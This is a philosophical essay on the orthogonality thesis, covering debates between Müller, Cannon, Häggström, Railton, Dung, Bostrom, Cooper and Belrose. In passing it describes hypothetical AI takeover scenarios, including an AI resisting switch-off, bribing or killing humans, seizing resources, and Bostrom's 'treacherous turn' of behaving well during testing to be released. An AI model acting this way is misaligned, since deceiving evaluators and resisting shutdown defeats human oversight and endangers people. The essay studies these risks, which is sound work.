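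This is a problem for the efficiency form, and how serious it is depends on the standard of efficiency. The paperclip maximizer in the earlier example needed a little over 10,002,000 bits. If translating "paperclip" into advanced physics takes another 100,000 bits, the agent is 1% longer. That breaks the rule that the lengths add up, but the agent could still meet Yudkowsky's standard of 95% efficiency. The agent that makes paperclips for pay also has to know what counts as one, so both agents need some of those extra bits. The remaining difference is that the paid agent can ask the aliens about doubtful cases, while the agent that wants paperclips has nobody to ask.

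Taylor also argues that coherent preferences go with high intelligence, because agents whose preferences conflict lose out. This does link intelligence to values, but only to their coherence, since a wish for paperclips and a wish for human happiness can both be coherent. She says the link also puts the existence form "in doubt", but that holds only for incoherent goals, which defenders had already excluded. In the discussion under her essay, she accepts that agents like paperclip maximizers seem possible and coherent.

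Taylor also estimates how close the truth is to full convergence. She treats the relationship between intelligence and values as an angle, where 90 degrees means they are independent and 0 means they converge, and guesses that it is about 3 degrees. One reader suspected 60. Taylor admits that it's unclear what her number means, since nobody has defined a way to measure the angle.

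## Checking that "intelligence" means the same thing throughout the argument

The proofs and constructions so far treat intelligence as skill at reaching whatever goals an agent has. The argument that AI is dangerous also uses the word in the premise that people will probably build highly intelligent AI. If the word has a different meaning there than in the orthogonality thesis, the conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true.

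For comparison, a good shot-putter can weigh 140 kilograms, and decathletes have to be good at the shot put. It doesn't follow that a good decathlete can weigh 140 kilograms, because decathletes also have to run 1,500 metres. To check the argument about AI, we can pick one definition of intelligence, substitute it for the word everywhere, and see whether each premise is still believable.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

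Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the argument fails this check. They reconstruct it like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it. (They call this the singularity claim.)
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (This is the orthogonality thesis.)
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to the extinction of humanity.

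Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but with a different meaning of intelligence in each. In the singularity claim, people imagine an agent like us with more of every mental ability, and they call this general intelligence. In the orthogonality thesis, intelligence is only instrumental, a skill at finding means to a given end. The argument is invalid because the meaning changes between the premises. Saying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence doesn't fix this, because the thesis would then cover only part of a superintelligence's intelligence, as with the decathlete.

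Müller and Cannon first try to repair the argument by using general intelligence in both premises. The orthogonality thesis then claims that an agent with all our abilities and more could have any goal at all. They doubt this because people can reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could ask whether that was worth doing, and stop. An intellect far beyond ours should be able to do the same. They consider four objections. Intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, be unwilling to do so, reflect without ever revising their goals, or revise them without acting on the new ones. Müller and Cannon reply that humans do sometimes reflect, revise their goals and act accordingly.

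The second attempt uses instrumental intelligence in both premises, which makes the singularity claim doubtful. Programs such as AlphaGo already play Go better than any human, but they aren't an existential risk. A program like that takes only the board into account. To become dangerous, it would have to notice that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame, where a frame is whatever counts as relevant to the problem. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A dangerous AI would have to think like the general, but it's unclear why an agent that can widen its frame that far would never consider whether its goal is worth having.

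Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved program called AlphaGo+++. Believers in the risk argument expect it to work out that robbing a bank would pay for a bribe, and that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. They apparently don't expect it to work out that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled way to separate the conclusions it would reach from those it wouldn't.

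Müller and Cannon also consider whether an extra assumption could rescue the argument. One is that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. But then people who warn about extinction would have to admit that it is bad only by their own standards. Another is that an AI could see what is right without being moved by it, which Müller and Cannon think needs its own defence.

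### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He argued that a superintelligence must be able to reflect on its goals, since humans can, and that it must act on them, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts towards. He found it unclear how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal, and thought this might depend on its design.

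The remaining possibility is that the AI reflects and doesn't revise its goal, which Häggström thinks would nearly always happen. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximizer to consider preserving ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, so it will nearly always refuse to change, as Gandhi would refuse the pill. The exceptions are cases where someone arranges for the change to result in more paperclips. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer becomes an ecosystem preserver, and promises 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximizer agrees because there will be more paperclips if it changes its goal.

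The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that".

In discussing AlphaGo+++, he distinguishes considering a statement from concluding that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything that we can, but more intelligence makes it harder to reach false conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. The statement that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal, is false if "utility" means games won, because the number of wins is the same either way. If "utility" means pleasure minus pain, the machine can conclude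 that the statement is true and have no reason to care.

### Who is right

Müller and Cannon are right that Bostrom's definitions differ. His definition of superintelligence covers practically every field, which would include moral reasoning, while his orthogonality thesis is about means-ends reasoning. Anyone who uses both needs to show that the thesis also holds for the broader ability.

But instrumental intelligence doesn't have to be narrow. Legg and Hutter's measure already requires success in a wide range of environments, which AlphaGo doesn't have. The general in the comparison isn't a clear counterexample either. She gives up a battle to win the war, and nothing in the story requires her to ask whether the war is worth winning. Likewise, the line between what AlphaGo+++ does and doesn't think about isn't arbitrary. A machine that thinks only about what affects how many games it wins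 has reason to consider whether someone can switch it off, but not whether winning is worthwhile, since that has no effect on its wins.

The singularity claim may also not require a superintelligence. Dung notes that an AI might be able to overpower humanity if it were better than humans in some strategically important domains. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

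Häggström goes too far when he suggests treating all intelligence as instrumental because he can't think of any part of it that doesn't serve some goal. An ability can serve a goal and also change it. For example, someone who studies medicine for the salary may come to care about patients. He also admits that his answer to Lindenfors is partly circular, since it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal like making paperclips, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

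The check on definitions comes out roughly like this:

| Meaning of "intelligence" in both premises | Could humans lose control of it? | Could it go with almost any goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at one game | No | Yes |
| Skill at reaching goals in almost any environment | Plausibly | Yes, at least for ideal agents |
| Every human ability, including reflection on goals | Plausibly | Only if reflection can leave a bad goal in place |
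| Every human ability, plus acting on moral truths | Plausibly | No, by definition |

The argument in the second row uses "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), for example, describes intelligence as means-ends reasoning and takes from the thesis only that high capability doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. If most possible goals would lead an agent to seek power, then before deployment we shouldn't be extremely confident that a new AI won't seek it. This argument avoids Müller and Cannon's objection, but its conclusion is much weaker than the claim that AI will probably be dangerous.

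Replying to readers online, the paper's authors restated the argument with a single premise about one AI that is both out of human control and able to have any goal. This removes the ambiguity and leaves the question of whether one AI could be both. They still thought it could not, because an AI would need a fairly high degree of generality to threaten humanity, and that much generality would rule out orthogonality. When a reader offered AIXI-tl as a counterexample, the authors accepted another commenter's answer that AIXI can't reason about goals.

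That is a fair answer about AIXI, but the chess agent in the work of Everitt and colleagues is a better counterexample. That agent considers changing its goal by replacing its utility function, judges the result by its current function, and makes no change. Müller and Cannon could reply that it never asks whether its current goal is a good one, but to ask that, it would need some other standard to judge by. They conceded online that they had no theory of how goals relate to one another, and that judging anything might require some goal that stays fixed.

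The objection depends on whether a highly intelligent agent would find a standard beyond its own goals and be motivated by it. If no such standard exists, Häggström's answer holds.

### Whether moral learning comes with general learning

Learning is one way that intelligence might lead to good goals. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests a "root connection" between learning to respond well to evidence and learning to respond well to ethically relevant features, such as harm or unfairness. If he is right, engineers could not leave ethical sensitivity out of a general intelligence without damaging its ability to solve problems.

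Some of Railton's evidence is about human development. A two-year-old's individual problem-solving is said to be comparable to a chimpanzee's. But two-year-olds spontaneously join others in a task, play their parts and share the rewards, which even adult chimpanzees don't do. Language depends on the same disposition, since talking to strangers is worthwhile only if enough of them are sincere. Railton concludes that much of what we call individual intelligence is social.

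He also cites research on psychopaths, who tend to have serious trouble paying attention, controlling their impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. People with Machiavellian personalities can be quite intelligent and do well by exploiting others. But Railton thinks that exploiting a community that produces knowledge is different from building one. His example is a fleet of self-driving cars, which will learn much faster if they share their data than if each keeps its own for strategic advantage.

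Moral judgment also seems to draw on general abilities. Railton polled students in his ethics lectures about runaway trolleys that will kill five workers. About 75% say you should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Some psychologists attribute this to a gut reaction against using muscular force, so he asked about a case in which you beckon to a man across the track, who steps in front of the trolley and dies. Although you never touch him, 60% to 70% still say you should not do it. But if you wave the five workers off the track, and another worker sees the gesture and steps onto the track, 70% to 90% approve. Most students would trust a roommate less for pushing the man, and they answer much the same about beckoning, but most report no change in trust for waving.

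Railton infers that the people polled are asking what kind of person would do such a thing, using the same understanding of people that lets them predict behaviour. He calls these polls only suggestive, but they are some evidence that ethical judgment is continuous with other thinking, at least in humans.

Dung replies with his distinction between moral ability and motivation. The thesis separates intelligence only from final goals, so it allows a superintelligence to excel at moral reasoning. This is a good reply to Müller and Cannon, who wrongly take the thesis to deny any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals.

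This reply is weaker against Railton. By "responsiveness" he means both detecting ethically relevant features and responding to them appropriately, which can include giving weight to other people's goals for their own sake. If that disposition develops together with general intelligence, caring comes with understanding. A better answer is that Railton's evidence comes from humans, in whom damage to one process may impair both kinds of learning, whereas an AI may learn what people value by predicting them. Some of the benefits he describes also require cooperation only as a means. Railton concludes that humans are more valuable to a superintelligence as partners than as "peons or fodder", but that depends on what humans can still offer it.

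As Dung points out, Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. His hypothesis is about what happens by default, so it is consistent with the thesis. Dung grants that if moral and general learning are entangled in this way, a superintelligence would very likely, though not necessarily, have good goals. That would undermine the argument for existential risk, but the existence form of the thesis would still be true.

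Humans seem to revise their final goals, so a critic can ask why a superintelligence wouldn't. Dung suggests that our final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is debatable, since hunger strikers put a cause above food, though they still feel hungry. He also suggests that training may fix an AI's goals separately from its reasoning, as he thinks reinforcement learning does, while human goals develop differently.

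### Belief, desire and Future Tuesdays

Dung's distinction between understanding morality and caring about it goes back to David Hume, who held that beliefs can't motivate anyone to act without a desire. Believing that it's raining will lead you to take an umbrella only if you want to stay dry. On this view, no amount of learning will give a paperclip maximizer a reason to stop unless what it learns connects with something it already wants.

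Hume's theory supports the thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis doesn't need it. Suppose that Hume was wrong, and that some beliefs, such as "killing is wrong", motivate by themselves. Bostrom describes three ways in which the thesis could still be true:

1. The agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever the belief adds. If a plan that kills a thousand people yields a million extra paperclips, and the moral belief weighs against it as much as losing ten paperclips would, the agent goes ahead.
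2. High intelligence might not entail having those beliefs.
3. It might be possible to build an intelligent system so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire, and to make it pursue any given goal.

The first way, giving the AI desires that override its moral beliefs, works if those beliefs only add some motivation, but fails if they always outweigh other desires. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, an essay by a moral realist, objects that developers can't simply program overriding desires into an AI, since they train it instead. But the existence form of the thesis doesn't require a method for building such an AI. The third way is harder to assess. In *Superintelligence 9*, a discussion of Bostrom's later book, one commentator remarks that an AI with no functional analogue of a belief or desire is hard to imagine but perhaps possible. The same commentator finds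 the second way harder to defeat, because it implies only that intelligence alone may not lead to true moral beliefs, not that a superintelligence will never have them.

Bostrom also says that his thesis concerns intelligence, not rationality, because some philosophers use "rationality" for something more demanding. He takes an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a man cares about his pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday, even though he knows how much the agony will hurt and will mind it as much as anyone on the day. Parfit thinks this pattern of concern is irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, and says only that the man need not be unintelligent, since he could be excellent at prediction and planning.

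The example is less clear-cut than it looks, because the man's preferences change when Tuesday comes. On Monday he would pay a dollar to move a mild pain from Wednesday to Tuesday, even if that made it agony. On Tuesday morning he would pay another dollar to move it back. He ends up with the original pain and two dollars less, which looks like a failure of planning as well as of values. He could avoid the loss by committing on Monday not to move the pain back, and an agent that wants paperclips every day doesn't have this problem.

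### From moral truth to moral machines

If there are moral truths and they motivate whoever knows them, a superintelligence might have to be good. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, raised moral realism as a possible weakness in the theory that he would later defend against Müller and Cannon. His 2021 paper sets out what the argument needs:

1. There are objective moral truths. (This is moral realism.)
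2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
3. Any such agent that knows them is compelled to act on them. (This is a strong kind of moral internalism.)
4. So any sufficiently intelligent agent will act morally.

Häggström calls the three premises together the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical that all three hold, but grants that if they do, his own account of how an AI would reflect on its goals mostly fails.

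Moral realism and moral internalism are each fairly popular among philosophers. Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 65.35% of metaethicists (who study the nature of morality) accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Among the same group, 41.18% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism and 44.80% towards its opposite, externalism. Among respondents from all fields, 41.01% favoured internalism and 39.33% externalism, according to PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*.

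The argument needs both doctrines to be true. If the two views were unrelated among metaethicists, about 27% would hold both (0.6535 × 0.4118). Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the overlap smaller. The two percentages allow an overlap as low as about 7%. Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the argument requires. Conditional internalists think that someone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it if they meet some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might not meet that condition. On many internalist views, other motives can also defeat the motivation, which allows Bostrom's first way.

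Dung's main reply grants the strong version, on which the link between judgment and motivation has no exceptions. He considers amoralists, people who understand morality very well but don't care about it, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice and is completely unmoved by it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such people could exist. They say that the professor isn't making genuine moral judgments and uses words like "ought" without fully meaning them. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, and it doesn't predict what moral expertise will cause someone to do. So a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and a strong internalist would conclude only that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting".

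Häggström's argument is still valid after this reply. If a superintelligence knows the moral truths, and knowing them includes making genuine moral judgments, then strong internalism guarantees motivation. But the reply makes the second premise much harder to support. Intelligence might produce everything the amoral professor has, which is enough to answer any moral question correctly, without producing the genuine moral judgments that internalists require. A realist now needs a reason to think that intelligence leads to those judgments too.

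*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that a being vastly smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. Similarly, Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays would start to care if he were fully rational. To the objection that an AI might gain only instrumental rationality, the paper replies that this is one part of general rationality, and that we have no more reason to expect an AI to be rational only about means than to expect it to reason well about everything except black holes. It adds that an AI able to take over the world would have to know calculus, which isn't about physical objects either, so there seems to be no reason it would miss the moral facts. On this view, a brilliant creationist is imaginable, but we should still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution.

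These comparisons have the same weakness as the earlier one with 2 + 2 = 5. A paperclip maximizer would make fewer paperclips if it got calculus wrong, but not if it was wrong about the value of paperclips, so the pressure that would correct its mathematics wouldn't correct its goal. Training might correct the goal if the trainers reward good moral judgment, but then the result depends on the trainers as well as on intelligence.

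Readers of the essay also pointed out that Parfit's man knows all the facts about pain and calendars, so more knowledge wouldn't cure him. If we define a sufficiently intelligent agent as one that would never have such a preference, we have assumed what the argument was supposed to prove. One reader, also a realist, compared possible sets of beliefs to a huge spider's web with many clusters, each as coherent as it could be. Reasoning moves a thinker towards a nearby cluster, but nothing marks out the true one, so an agent with a bad starting point may become perfectly coherent and still be wrong. The essay's writer answered that reasoning also lets us grasp deep new truths. Neither of them has a test that would settle the disagreement.

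More recent work hasn't closed the gap. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real as mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree on values, and that an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective values even if its designers don't want it to. This argument depends heavily on the word "genuine", as the internalist's does. The paper also holds that moral agents can break moral rules but not physical laws, which makes it hard to see why knowing the moral rules would guarantee that an AI keeps them.

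*Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* claims that any agent that pursues a goal has to rank some things above others. It concedes that this ranking may apply only to the steps towards the final goal, which can stay fixed. For example, a paperclip maximizer will rank steel above sand without becoming any kinder.

A superintelligence with morally right goals might still not be benign, in the sense of causing people no serious harm. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book about what would follow if hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, were objectively true. A superintelligence that acted on it would want to turn matter into the arrangement that yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so it would kill us. Bostrom suggested leaving the Milky Way to humans and converting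 almost everything else. Dung says that if our extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it, but few people who ask whether AI is safe would be satisfied with that answer.

Nobody knows whether the Tall Order is true, so Häggström treats it as lowering the risk of catastrophe without removing it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true, and we give it a 30% chance of being true. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 10%, or 7%. Zero is optimistic, because objective morality might require something catastrophic for humans.

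He also describes a middle position, based on comments from Armstrong. An AI that keeps revising its final goal may eventually settle on one. If the orthogonality thesis holds, it could settle on almost any goal. If the Tall Order holds, it can settle on only one. But there might be a limited number of goals it could settle on, some good for us and some terrible, and designers would then have to start the AI with a goal close enough to a good one. This possibility resembles Incompleteness, and philosophers can't rule it out by refuting moral realism, since goals might be unstable under reflection for reasons unrelated to moral truth.

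The realist essay puts the probability that the orthogonality thesis is true at about 50%. In the discussion, a reader asked whether the essay denied that almost any combination of intelligence and values could occur in principle, or only that a very smart being would be likely to accept values such as wanting to turn everyone into paperclips. The writer agreed that the real issue was probability. On that reading, even a committed realist can accept the existence form, and the dispute is about which minds people are likely to make.

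## Judging the step from possible goals to likely goals

The argument that AI will probably be dangerous needs a premise about which minds people are likely to make, and the existence form of the thesis supports that premise much less than many people think.

### What follows from the existence form

In symbols, the belief that high intelligence guarantees a benign goal is that, for some high level of intelligence *n*,

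∀*a*: if I(*a*) ≥ *n*, then G(*a*) is benign

We can refute this with only the existence form and one harmful goal, such as killing as many people as possible. By the existence form, some possible agent has that goal and an intelligence of at least *n*, and that agent is a counterexample. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, stated the thesis at the right strength when he described it as the claim that there is "no necessary connection between high intelligence and benevolence".

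If the orthogonality thesis covers every logically possible agent, its counterexample to the claim that all superintelligences will be benign might be a version of AIXI that nobody could ever run. Someone could accept that counterexample and still believe that every superintelligence people can build will be benign. Refuting that belief requires the form of the thesis that covers agents people can build, and the arguments for that form are weaker.

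Neither form implies a probability that an AI will have a given goal. The symbol ∃ means that at least one such agent is possible, and a possible agent may never be built. If people eventually make 1,000 superintelligences, the existence form is consistent with any number of them being benign, from none to all 1,000, because the missing kinds could still exist as designs that nobody used.

We can't get the probability that an AI will have harmful goals by treating all possible agents as equally likely. There are infinitely many possible agents with benign goals and infinitely many with harmful ones, so we can't calculate the share with harmful goals without first assigning weights to the agents. Counting goals and comparing their simplicity are attempts to supply those weights, and each adds a premise to the orthogonality thesis.

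Cooper describes ways benign goals could be the norm even if the existence form is true. Developers overwhelmingly want AI that is compatible with human life, and instilling such motives may be about as easy as instilling any others. Or alien motives may be possible but so hard to design from scratch that people copy evolved brains instead, which come with familiar motives.

The thesis doesn't show that an AI will have a fixed goal. As one commenter points out, the possible minds include some whose goals drift, some whose goals other people can change, and some with no goals at all. People who say that developers must get an AI's goal right the first time need to argue separately that the goal will be stable and hard to correct.

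### How far the thesis should change anyone's mind

Learning that the thesis is true can still be a reason to worry more. Say that a reader gives a probability of 10% to the hypothesis that superintelligence is necessarily benign. If that hypothesis is false, the reader expects a benign outcome 70% of the time. The total is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73

Learning that the thesis is true eliminates the 10% hypothesis and leaves 70%. The probability of a bad outcome rises from 27% to 30%.

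More generally, let *q* be the reader's probability for necessity and *p* the chance of a benign outcome without it. The risk before the update is (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*), and afterwards it is 1 − *p*. The risk therefore grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − *q*), whatever *p* is. With *p* at 70%, the figures are:

| Probability given to necessity | Benign outcome, before | Benign outcome, after | Growth in risk |
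|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70.3% | 70% | 1.01 times |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 1.11 times |
| 50% | 85% | 70% | 2 times |
| 90% | 97% | 70% | 10 times |

The update is large only for a reader who thought it likely that intelligence necessarily makes an AI benign. Such readers may exist. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, written by a moral realist, gives the thesis about a 50% chance. If the other 50% were assigned to the view that intelligence necessarily makes an AI benign, a proof of the thesis would double the paper's estimate of the risk. But the paper seems to mean something weaker than necessity, in which case the effect would be smaller.

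The thesis can also make a reader more hopeful, because it implies that benign goals are possible as well as harmful ones. Suppose a reader gives 10% to "necessarily benign", 20% to "necessarily harmful" and 70% to neither, and again puts the chance of a benign outcome at 70% if neither is true. The total probability of a benign outcome is then 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 59%. Learning the thesis rules out both kinds of necessity and raises the figure to 70%.

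These calculations assume that the 70% doesn't change. It shouldn't if the reader learns only that certain agents are possible. But people usually learn the thesis from an argument, and the argument may also affect their estimate. Part of the reader's 70% might come from a vague feeling that clever beings tend to be good. The story of the aliens who pay for paperclips suggests that wanting paperclips wouldn't make an agent any worse at planning, which could weaken that feeling and lower the 70% to 60%. But that drop would come from the reasons for the efficiency form, which are open to dispute in a way that the bare existence form is not.

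### The charge that people slide between claims

Cooper complains that people who worry about AI move between three claims as though they were one:

- **Possible.** Almost any motivation could go with high intelligence, so AI will not necessarily be benign.
- **Substantially likely.** There is a substantial chance that AI will not be benign, so caution is wise until we can be very confident that it will be.
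- **Almost certain.** Intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship, so AI is extremely unlikely to be compatible with human life.

Cooper calls this a motte-and-bailey argument, after a type of medieval castle with a strong tower (the motte) beside a pleasant courtyard that is hard to defend (the bailey). Someone argues for the ambitious claim, retreats to the modest one when challenged, and returns to the ambitious one when the challenger has gone.

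Besides independence, the claim of near certainty requires that only a tiny fraction of possible motivations are compatible with human life, and that making an AI is like drawing a motivation at random. Without these two premises, independence is consistent with nearly every AI being benign, as in population B of the earlier example. Independence is itself an extreme claim. One critic points out that it would make a superintelligence as likely as a human to have goals about phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought was released by burning things.

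Cooper ran two small online polls to find out how common the confusion was in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. In one, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. Someone then pointed out that respondents might have taken "no relationship" to mean "no strict logical implication". In the other poll, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 people chose options about theoretical possibility, but an early comment that the statistical reading was clearly false probably put people off choosing it.

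The polls gave opposite results, and each has a flaw that could explain its result. Cooper guesses that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis read it as a claim of independence. That range is too wide to show much more than that some people do.

Some papers move from possible goals to likely goals. Cooper points to one that compares the value of work on emergency foods with that of work on AI safety, and that cites Bostrom for the claim that a machine's goals are "essentially arbitrary". *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft philosophy paper, says orthogonality suggests that any superintelligent AI is "unlikely to have desires like ours". The existence form of the thesis does not support that claim about probability.

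Another of Cooper's examples is less clearly a mistake. Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, asked why we should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space without a specific reason to think we will. His argument about likelihood relies on the further premise that developers are in effect aiming blindly. That premise may be false, but Miles doesn't infer likelihood from possibility alone.

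### Belrose's objection and Bostrom's book

*Deconstructing Bostrom's Classic Argument for AI Doom* (Belrose 2024) is a long discussion of the thesis between the AI researcher Nora Belrose and Lance Bush, a social psychologist and philosopher. Belrose thinks the thesis is trivial, false or unintelligible, depending on how we read it. On this view, it is trivial as a claim about what is logically possible and false as a claim about how often goals and intelligence levels occur together. Belrose also thinks the definitions of "intelligence" and "goal" that make the thesis trivially true are bad ones.

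This objection applies best to the existence form. The efficiency form isn't trivial, and Belrose has separately attacked it, arguing that training data is scarcer for some goals than for others. One reader who replied to Belrose preferred to call the existence form "extremely obvious" rather than trivial, because some people deny it.

Belrose also thinks that, on the most straightforward reading, chapters 7 and 8 of Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, commit the fallacy of treating the possible as probable. Belrose argues that Bostrom would otherwise have had little need to mention such a weak thesis.

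The same reader answered by quoting the book, where Bostrom writes that a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi is possible and "in fact technically a lot easier" to build than one with humane values. He infers that "absent a special effort" the first superintelligence may have some such random or simple goal. The reader found two points in this passage. The first, that we can't assume things will go well, follows from orthogonality. The second is that simple goals are easier to instil, which would make them more likely. The reader disagreed with the second point but considered it a doubtful premise, not a fallacy. The reader also thought Bostrom should have explicitly warned against the fallacy and is partly to blame when people commit it.

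The inference to what the first superintelligence may be like seems to depend on the claim that simple goals are easier to build into an AI, so a critic should attack that claim. Still, Bostrom made it easy to think that the inference rests on the orthogonality thesis alone. In 2012 he wrote that the pi machine was "probably technically easier" to build, and he drew no conclusion about the first superintelligence. In 2014 he wrote that it was "in fact" "a lot easier", and he drew that conclusion right after summarizing the orthogonality thesis. Cooper notes that the claim about simple goals also conflicts with the independence of intelligence and goals, since it implies that advanced AIs would tend towards goals of a particular kind.

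Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), reconstructs the argument of chapter 8 step by step:

1. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and shape the future.
2. The orthogonality thesis is true.
3. By instrumental convergence, a superintelligence is likely to want more and more resources.
4. So the first superintelligence may be able to shape the future, "could easily" have goals unlike ours, and would probably want unlimited resources.
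5. Humans are made of useful resources and depend on many others to survive.
6. So the first superintelligence could have both the power and a reason to do things that lead to human extinction.

Orthogonality supports the "could" in line 4 but not the "easily". The conclusion in line 6 is only that extinction could happen, while Bostrom asks in his chapter title whether doom is the default outcome. The answer depends partly on what share of the AIs people might build first have harmful goals, and the thesis is consistent with both a low share and a high one. Suppose the first superintelligence has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and an AI with that advantage and a harmful goal would cause a catastrophe 90% of the time. If 2% of the AIs people might build first have harmful goals, the risk is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.9, or 0.9%. If 90% of them do, the risk is 40.5%.

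Danaher also considers the reply that developers could test an AI in a safe setting before releasing it. Bostrom answers that an unfriendly AI with enough intelligence would behave well during the test so that it would be released. He calls the later change of behaviour a treacherous turn. Danaher finds this plausible but is troubled by the implication that no amount of good behaviour could rule out a treacherous turn, so we might already have built such an AI without knowing it.

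Suppose we estimate, before testing an AI, that it has a 30% chance of being harmful. If harmful and benign AIs are both certain to pass, a pass leaves the figure at 30%. If a harmful AI would fail half the time and a benign one would always pass, a pass lowers the figure to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.7), or about 18%. When tests are uninformative, our estimate depends almost entirely on what we believed beforehand, and the existence form of the orthogonality thesis doesn't supply that starting figure.

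### How carefully Bostrom and Armstrong worded it

Bostrom's 2012 paper is mostly careful not to treat possible goals as likely ones. He writes that artificial minds "can have" bizarre goals and "need not care" about what humans care about, and that the theses point to "potential dangers". He also writes that we can't blithely assume a superintelligence will "necessarily" share our values, though some people leave out "necessarily" when they repeat the remark.

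Other phrases also make it easy to mistake a claim about possible goals for one about likely goals. "Freely vary" and "independence" both sound like descriptions of how goals and intelligence do vary. Before stating the thesis, Bostrom also remarks that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to create than one with human values. His conclusion repeats this in the same sentence as the claim that such an AI is "no less possible". Someone reading quickly will remember only that we should expect AIs with pointless goals.

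Armstrong expected Belrose's complaint. He admits that people who don't believe in objective moral truths may find the orthogonality thesis too obvious to need defending, but he defended it because he found the opposite view surprisingly common. When he posted a draft online, he said the paper would succeed if it forced people who hold that view to argue for it instead of assuming it.

But his paper begins with a different kind of evidence, the list of scientists, which he takes as a hint that intelligence and ethics vary independently "to some extent". That is a claim about correlation in a population. He then asks whether the same relation would hold in AI, which also sounds like a question about correlation, but his argument is about which agents can exist.

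Armstrong's conclusion has a similar problem. He writes that we "cannot rely on" an agent to be moral just because it is superintelligent. Cooper objects that people rely on many things that aren't certain, such as economic patterns. In ordinary English, "you can't rely on it" means that the chance of failure is big enough to matter, and Armstrong's arguments don't show that. Armstrong also says that there are "no shortcuts" to learning an AI's goals, but if 99% of superintelligences were benign, knowing that an AI was superintelligent would be a very good shortcut.

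### What the existence form is good for

A nearly trivial claim can still be useful if people keep assuming it's false. The existence form refutes the claim that every AI will end up valuing all sapient life, however its makers design it, and the claim that every AI will end up caring only about its own survival.

A post replying to Belrose recalls that Yudkowsky used to run an organisation for creating advanced AI. His argument for building it was roughly that whatever the meaning of life turns out to be, a superintelligence could achieve it better than we can, so we should build one. The argument didn't explain why the machine would pursue the meaning of life in particular. The post illustrates this by replacing "the meaning of life" with "turn the world into paperclips". A superintelligence could do that better than we can too, but nobody would accept that as a reason to build one. Yudkowsky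 later changed his mind, partly through thinking about orthogonality.

A commenter replied that there are other ways to reject the old argument, and that the thesis can even encourage people to go ahead. If an AI can have any goal, a developer may think it's enough to pick a good one, and the thesis doesn't show that this would be difficult. This is a fair point, and it confirms that the thesis alone doesn't favour caution or speed.

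*Orthogonality*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents the thesis as a conversation between birds. The birds have evolved to feel that a nest is correct only if it has a prime number of stones, such as thirteen but not nine. One bird explains that an alien that pursues something else is not disagreeing with them about whether thirteen is correct. This is the earlier point that wanting paperclips involves no mistake of fact, though a moral realist would dispute the comparison.

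On Arbital, Yudkowsky says the thesis matters because it is a key premise in two policy propositions. The first is that people can build a nice AI. The second is that people can try and fail, and the AI will not then automatically decide to be nice.

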